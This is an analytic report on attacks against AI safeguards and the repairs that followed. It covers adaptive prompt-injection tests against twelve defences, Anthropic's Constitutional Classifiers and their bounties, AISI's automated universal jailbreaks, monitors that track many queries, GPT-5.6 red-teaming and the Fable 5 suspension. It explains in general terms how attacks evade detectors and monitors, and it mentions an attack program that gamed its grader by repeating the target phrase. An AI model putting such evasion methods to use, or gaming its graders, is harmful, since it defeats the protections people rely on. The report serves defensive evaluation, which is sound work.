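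Data Sentinel also depends on a hidden test. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats the data as hostile if the detector doesn't repeat the key. Its inventors reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues found text that didn't stop the detector from repeating the key but still redirected the main model to a different task, which the main model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

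The table shows the AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the median number of attempts before the search first succeeded, leaving out scenarios where it never did.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
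| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard both stopped the fixed attack completely, so a test with that attack alone would have rated them equal and perfect.

### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare human contestants with the automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29, although nobody had told the contestants which defence, if any, they faced.

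The comparison favours the human contestants, because many of them tried each scenario independently while the search had a single run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model. But the success rate per submission is a poor guide to a defence's strength. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and only 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how much practice they had.

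Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated attacks are necessary for testing a defence but not sufficient. They advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily attack. They also warn against trusting automated graders. While attacking StruQ, their program learned to get a high score by repeating the target phrase many times, which was not evidence of whether the defence worked. They therefore checked every reported success by hand.

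### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. A defence that only delays an attacker might still be worth having, but the delays here were short, with a median of 46 attempts or fewer for every defence in the table. The reinforcement-learning attacks required more resources because they used a private model with no safety training, which most attackers don't have.

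The automated search also had access to information that a real attacker might lack, such as each filter's confidence score. The contestants didn't get those scores, but they could watch the assistant work, whereas someone who hides text in a web page may never learn how a stranger's assistant responded.

Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the twelve success rates don't form a ranking. The 98% for RPO and the 71% for PIGuard, for example, come from different tasks with different definitions of success. The rows of the table are easier to compare because they share a model and a benchmark.

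Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on jailbreaks, and the other ten on prompt injection. The attacker could work on each jailbreak request separately, so even a 100% success rate against those two defences doesn't demonstrate a universal jailbreak.

Nasr and colleagues also left out some important defences. They didn't test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and they skipped CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The re-test is strong evidence against defences that need a model to recognise an attack, particularly if their inventors tested them only on known attacks, but it doesn't show that every possible defence fails.

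### Replies and later tests

In the current version of the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues cite the re-test and state that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They also report that one such attack of their own, a gradient search, succeeded 47.1% of the time against their model and 98.1% of the time against the undefended model.

Two of them, Chen and Wagner, then helped to develop a replacement. Wagner had also worked on the 2018 re-test of image defences. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier training failed because it graded whole replies. If an assistant summarises the pancake recipe correctly but adds the hidden praise for a frying pan, a single grade doesn't identify which part was wrong.

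SecOPD grades every token. The model in training writes a reply to the page with the injection. The original model then reads the same page without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. The feedback on token *zₜ* is

*Aₜ* = log *π₀*(*zₜ* | clean page, earlier tokens) − log *π*(*zₜ* | page with injection, earlier tokens).

Tokens about pancakes are likely with or without the injection, so their scores stay near zero. The frying pan makes little sense without the injection, so its tokens get strongly negative scores and training makes them less likely.

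Peng and colleagues tested this with PISmith, an attack that trains a new attacking model against each defence. With ten tries per example, it succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. SecOPD's average performance on ordinary tasks stayed level with the undefended model's. They say this challenges the view that nobody can rely on a model to be secure, but they expect that future attacks may break their defence.

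There are reasons for caution about SecOPD's result. It was tested against PISmith only on a benchmark of text replies. On AgentDojo, where the earlier defence had collapsed, it was tested only against a fixed attack. PISmith can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training defence, reports that in most of its own runs PISmith never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* therefore makes no claim about adaptive attacks. PISmith found some successful attacks against SecOPD, so the 9.0% is more informative than a zero would be. Even if that result holds up, SecOPD can't prevent jailbreaks, because it treats the user's own text as trusted.

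Other tests in 2026 found that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, though sometimes by less. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best attack on each defence of a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Like the filter that blocks digits in the mathematics tutor's replies, this code checks only the output, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

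*Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research has discovered attack algorithms that outperform earlier ones against language models, although Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Newer models are also harder to attack, at least for an attacker with few attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of adaptive injections when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget.

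## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–2026

Nasr and colleagues left Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers out of their re-test, but other attackers have spent thousands of hours on them. Anthropic built these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has published results for several versions, including some of the failures, and these results show how a strong empirical defence fares under repeated attack and repair.

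### How the first version worked

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. Their list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. They then used language models to turn the list into training examples.

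1. A model with no refusal training writes requests covering every category on the list, and then writes harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.
5. The researchers add harmless text from contractors, so that the classifiers learn to leave ordinary use alone.

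If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

Two language models learn from this data, one as an input classifier and one as an output classifier. The output classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a harmful reply partway through. Let *y* be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the complete reply is harmful. Training minimises

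The training loss is *λ* × (the next-token prediction loss) − ∑ₜ [ *y* log *pₜ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *pₜ*) ].

The sum rewards estimates that come close to *y* early in the reply. The first term, with weight *λ*, continues to train the classifier to predict text, which helps prevent it from overfitting its training examples.

Once the system has stopped a reply, it can't take the decision back, so a single high score settles the matter. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by setting

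*pₜ* = (1 − *ω*) × (the score at token *t*) + *ω* × (the highest score so far),

and raising *ω* from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. With *ω* at 1, the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable if it happens from the start.

### The bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

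The participants received ten questions about weapons. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. A language model graded the answers against a list of expected facts. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000, but none of the 113 reports met the standard. One appeared to meet it at first, but the researchers traced the result to a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

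Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Nine reports of such partial jailbreaks each included answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply that many high-scoring answers were long and padded, which earned them points from the grader without making them very useful. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report included answers to more than five questions.

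Partial success is also less useful in a project with many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions by combining several reports. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so an attacker who needed help only with easy steps would have a far better chance.

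The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell such a system, so the bounty showed only that the method could resist attack with a high rate of false positives.

### A usable version and a public test

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, using a much longer list of harmless content. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which could be due to chance. False positives rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

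This evaluation used a fixed set of prompts, although some were attacks designed to get past classifiers. The usable version's robustness was therefore less well tested than that of the prototype, which people had attacked for two months.

Anthropic then ran a stronger test from 3 to 10 February 2025, letting anyone try to jailbreak a protected model on eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, that another's was borderline, and that the other two had not met the contest's criteria for one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

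Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have watched for users who kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Still, the week of public testing exposed a weakness that the two-month bounty had not found.

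### The redesign of January 2026

Anthropic began deploying models with these safeguards in May 2025. Government testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then found universal jailbreaks tailored to the defence, and Anthropic used them to improve its filters. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the main weakness was that the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the reply, which let attackers disguise an exchange so that neither half looked harmful by itself.

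The disguise also makes the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two jailbreaks of this kind it scored 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the request while the model is still writing. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of it to screen all the traffic and pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%. The small classifier can be allowed many false alarms because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

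In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula applied to the activations that the protected model computes anyway. For each token *t*, the probe takes the activations *aₜ* from all the model's layers and computes

*zₜ* = *w* · *aₜ* + *b*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In training, the probe averages this score over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't raise an alarm. The logistic function then turns the average, *z̄ₜ*, into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

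Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start the same way as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings intermediate scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄ₜ*), so a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The loss barely penalises the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but it heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

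The probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system based its decision on

0.55 × (the probe's score) + 0.45 × (the classifier's score).

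The combination works better than either part alone because the two parts make different mistakes. The parts' scores on jailbreak attempts agree less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

### The red-teaming record

Cunningham and colleagues paid red teamers up to $35,000 to attack the successive designs. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

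| System | Running cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

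The final system costs much less to run than earlier versions, at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. That earlier figure came from a small sample and from classifiers trained on a different list. In the comparison above, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. All of these rates are low, and the false-positive rates may be lower still, because the figures include any harmful requests that the system was right to refuse.

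The evidence for better security rests on small numbers. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but a count of one or none would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But the February 2025 demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate, 1,736 hours of testing would find none about 63% of the time. The contests also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models, so none of these comparisons is exact.

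The results also depended on who the attackers were. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the table's third row, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These figures cover only traffic that passes through the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its own report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where people rate Claude's answers to help train it. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Like the software error in the first bounty, this was a failure in how Anthropic deployed the classifiers, so red teaming the classifiers themselves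 would not have revealed it.

### The automated attack of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, AISI announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI checked for specific technical details in the answers to harmful questions that the attack had not used during its search, and graded each answer accordingly. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when AISI added basic prompting. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score reached 75.6%, and the attack cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries.

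Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten the classifiers without inside access, and that AISI's attack would have met the company's bounty standard for a universal jailbreak. AISI didn't specify in its announcement which version of the classifiers it attacked, so the result doesn't show that the January redesign failed.

The $330 covers only the queries. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack also triggered the safeguards many times, and AISI says an ordinary account with so many flags would probably have been banned. AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An attacker without this exemption would have needed a supply of new accounts, which would have raised the price and given the companies more chances to notice.

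AISI told both companies about the attack before publishing, and withheld its code and some details of the method. Both companies then developed measures against it. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, because the attack is a general search method and not a fixed text that a developer can add to the training data. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

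### Detection across many queries

A classifier that judges each exchange separately lets an attacker fail any number of times without consequence. Someone who sends hundreds of thousands of blocked messages behaves very differently from an ordinary user, but a system can take this into account only if it keeps a record of earlier messages.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one way to do this for cyberattacks spread over many conversations. The monitor groups related conversations, adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. If an ordinary monitor raises an alarm at a score of 0.8, five conversations that each score 0.5 would all get past it, but their total of 2.5 could be high enough to flag the group.

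In simulated traffic with a large amount of harmless activity, this monitor caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same false-positive rate. It did much better when there was less harmless activity. The researchers write that it helps catch this kind of misuse "but does not solve" the problem. Its false-positive rate was 1.47%, about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system refuses. At that rate, a company might use it to choose accounts for closer inspection, but would be unlikely to use it to block users automatically.

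Anthropic has since added another layer of detection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that briefly prompts Claude after each reply to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can also miss a well-disguised jailbreak.

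Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

This kind of detection works best against attackers who need many attempts or a long series of answers. It can lead to a ban and show Anthropic which weakness to repair, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read.

### What an attack costs

Breaking these classifiers now takes more work. A crowd of volunteers found the first universal jailbreak in a week, while AISI's automated attack took specialists months to develop. AISI notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who have less time and money and would struggle to build such an attack. The classifiers may work well against those attackers even though experts can break them.

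That protection depends partly on the expert's method staying private. Most of the cost of AISI's attack was in developing it, and each further use would require only a few hundred dollars and a supply of accounts. If someone published a working program, a much less skilled attacker could use it, at least until the companies fixed the weakness. AISI's decision to withhold its code helps keep the attack expensive.

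Jailbreaking has also become harder only where a company has invested in preventing it. Davies, who leads AISI's work on jailbreaks, described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment by companies, including in separate classifiers, and little of it to models becoming more capable. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be much harder to jailbreak without further work on safeguards.

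Anthropic has continued to make repairs, including a new classifier for Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks one recently reported technique in over 99% of cases. So far, every round of repairs has left vulnerabilities for later attackers to find.

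## Two model releases in 2026: GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

In 2026, attack and repair also took place in the few weeks around product launches, when developers faced release deadlines and government scrutiny. Testers broke OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round of testing before the model's release in July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June with no known universal jailbreak, but three days later the US government forced it off the market over a much more limited jailbreak.

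### An unverified repair

AISI had already tested GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 carried out a complete 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, with nobody defending the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's experts then took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the same model. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those in which the model works through a long task as an agent.

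OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. AISI could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration issue, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The final version may have worked, but the public was using GPT-5.5 before AISI could confirm this.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, describes several layers of protection against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

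- The model itself has refusal training.
- In Sol and Terra, classifiers read the model's internal activations while it writes, much as Anthropic's probes do. If they raise an alarm, the system pauses the reply until a second check has decided whether the content is harmful.
- A monitor covers every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier looks for text about the sensitive subjects and passes it to a reasoning model, which compares it with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk replies.
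- OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitor, and it can restrict or ban them.

OpenAI trained the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers so that the layers would tend to make different mistakes. On a deliberately difficult test set, the two-stage monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Even the lower detection rate could provide good protection against an ordinary attacker who needs several harmful replies, but a universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again.

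Sol's refusal training improved less than the safeguards around the model. Without those safeguards, Sol scored 0.981 on a safety test built from real cybersecurity requests, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. But it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI attacked it with elaborate jailbreaks spread over many messages. OpenAI says Sol's full cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also block some harmless requests, which users can send to a less capable model instead.

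### 700,000 hours of automated search

Before the release, OpenAI ran programs that searched for universal jailbreaks. They used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. That is about 80 years on one chip, or about a month on a thousand.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, in runs where the attacker had to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of actions. With blocking off, Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, whereas two of those that beat Anthropic's classifiers had lowered Claude's score on science questions by a third or more. With blocking on, the attacker completed 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added further measures, the same attack completed none.

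That zero applies to one attack, which OpenAI had studied before it made the repair. It is good evidence that the repair stopped that jailbreak, but weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one.

### What the human testers found

From 3 June, four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI let them read the monitor's written reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which no real attacker could do. OpenAI says that it dealt with all of their findings before the launch.

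AISI had similar access, and OpenAI also gave it the exact wording of the policy that the monitor enforces. They worked in rounds in which AISI reported its jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or describe each one, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of these let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them. On public benchmarks, the jailbroken model seemed as capable as before.

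Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported. AISI expects more red teaming to find similar ones.

People outdid the automated search, although the published figures don't allow an exact comparison because OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for AISI's jailbreaks. The best automated attack found in 700,000 hours of computing completed a tenth of the tasks, and one set of repairs stopped it. A few people with a clear view of the defence found new universal jailbreaks after every repair. People also outdid the automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

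FAR.AI's tests of Sol used cheaper attacks based on known tricks and found no universal jailbreak. By contrast, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300. Sol's safeguards evidently stop a person who collects tricks from the internet, even if they don't stop AISI. That person can still use another company's model, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures everyone's security by the weakest leading model.

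### From minutes to hours

AISI's best-known evidence that safeguards are improving is the increase in the time its experts need to break them. In 2025, it reported a 40-fold increase, from minutes to hours, for biological misuse. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the "hours" for GPT-5.6 are for cybersecurity, so they aren't part of the same series. Still, a team with privileged access needed less than a day or so of expert work to develop universal jailbreaks for each of these two leading OpenAI models.

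Time is also an awkward measure because testers learn from each model they attack. OpenAI says the private red teamers it invites back for every launch build up knowledge and techniques, and the same is presumably true of AISI. If a more experienced team takes the same six hours, the defence has become stronger. The access that OpenAI gave AISI for GPT-5.6 also makes the defence look weaker by this measure, since an outsider would have had to guess why each attempt failed.

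However, the six hours cover only finding the jailbreak, which an attacker can then reuse throughout a campaign. For comparison, a human expert would need more than three times as long to carry out the simulated network attack that GPT-5.5 sometimes completed.

There are also large differences between companies that the averages don't show. In his talk on AISI's testing, Davies says his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. He also reports that when AISI compared resistance to jailbreaks with scores on capability benchmarks, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

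### The launch and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

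According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also begun to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any successful jailbreaks, although this lost it some goodwill.

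On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone.

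Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an administration official told the news site Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the claim had alarmed the administration about possible risks to national security. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, and the model in Amazon's report as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

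This understandably worried officials. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users, so a flaw in the safeguards could in principle give users everything Mythos 5 can do.

### How much the jailbreak gave away

Anthropic replied that this jailbreak exposed very little and was narrow, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

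Anthropic never meant to block all searches for vulnerabilities, because programmers need to find vulnerabilities to fix them. It aims to stop Fable 5 only from finding those that other widely available models can't find. It also blocks the model from writing exploits automatically. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak fell within the classifiers' safety margin, among requests that are mostly acceptable.

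The comparison with other models is good evidence that attackers gained nothing from these findings. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have been used to find harder vulnerabilities in other software. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but its published comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report. Most of what the public knows about that report also comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose from the suspension.

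Anthropic disputed the standard as well as the facts. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would set a rule that, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. In its later post, Anthropic said it was "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks, and had already predicted that someone would eventually find a universal one for Fable 5.

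AISI had broken every system it tested, which supports the factual part of this argument. GPT-5.6 makes the choice of standard look even more important. It went on general release in July although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more. A rule against any jailbreak would have kept both models off the market. If the rule had covered only universal jailbreaks, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale in June, and the release of GPT-5.6 would have been in doubt.

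### The return and its price

On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the model returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that both are "extraordinarily strong".

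The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained before the suspension that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, the fix was a bad trade-off. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, blocking it protects very little, while programmers face the classifier's false alarms every day. The system even passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. The fix makes more sense as part of a settlement with the government, or as a precaution in case the technique could do more than Amazon's examples showed.

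### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no common scale for judging it. The White House and Anthropic began working on one while the models were still offline, according to a Politico report relayed in The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*. In July, Anthropic published a draft it had prepared with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

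The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions.

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
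- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the points determines the level. Assessors may then raise it, for example if the developer cannot quickly repair the weakness, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools do, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but one that produces the same result today is a CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

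If Anthropic is right about Amazon's findings, they would also be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale in the middle of that dispute, so readers may reasonably be wary of it. Its principle is still sound, since a jailbreak does little damage if it only provides what people can already get, but it is hard to decide what they can already get. Anthropic counts other publicly available models among the existing tools. A capable model with poor safeguards therefore lowers the rating of jailbreaks for every well-protected model with similar abilities, and the ratings may fall while the world becomes more dangerous.

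In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, took over the idea and released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. It consists of four scores, each from 0 to 3. The table shows the lowest and highest values of each score, as explained in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

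| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as much as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of offensive work |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

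The two capability scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain weighted most heavily. A company should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then. Six months after Fable 5 was suspended, companies and governments still had no finished scale to apply to future cases.

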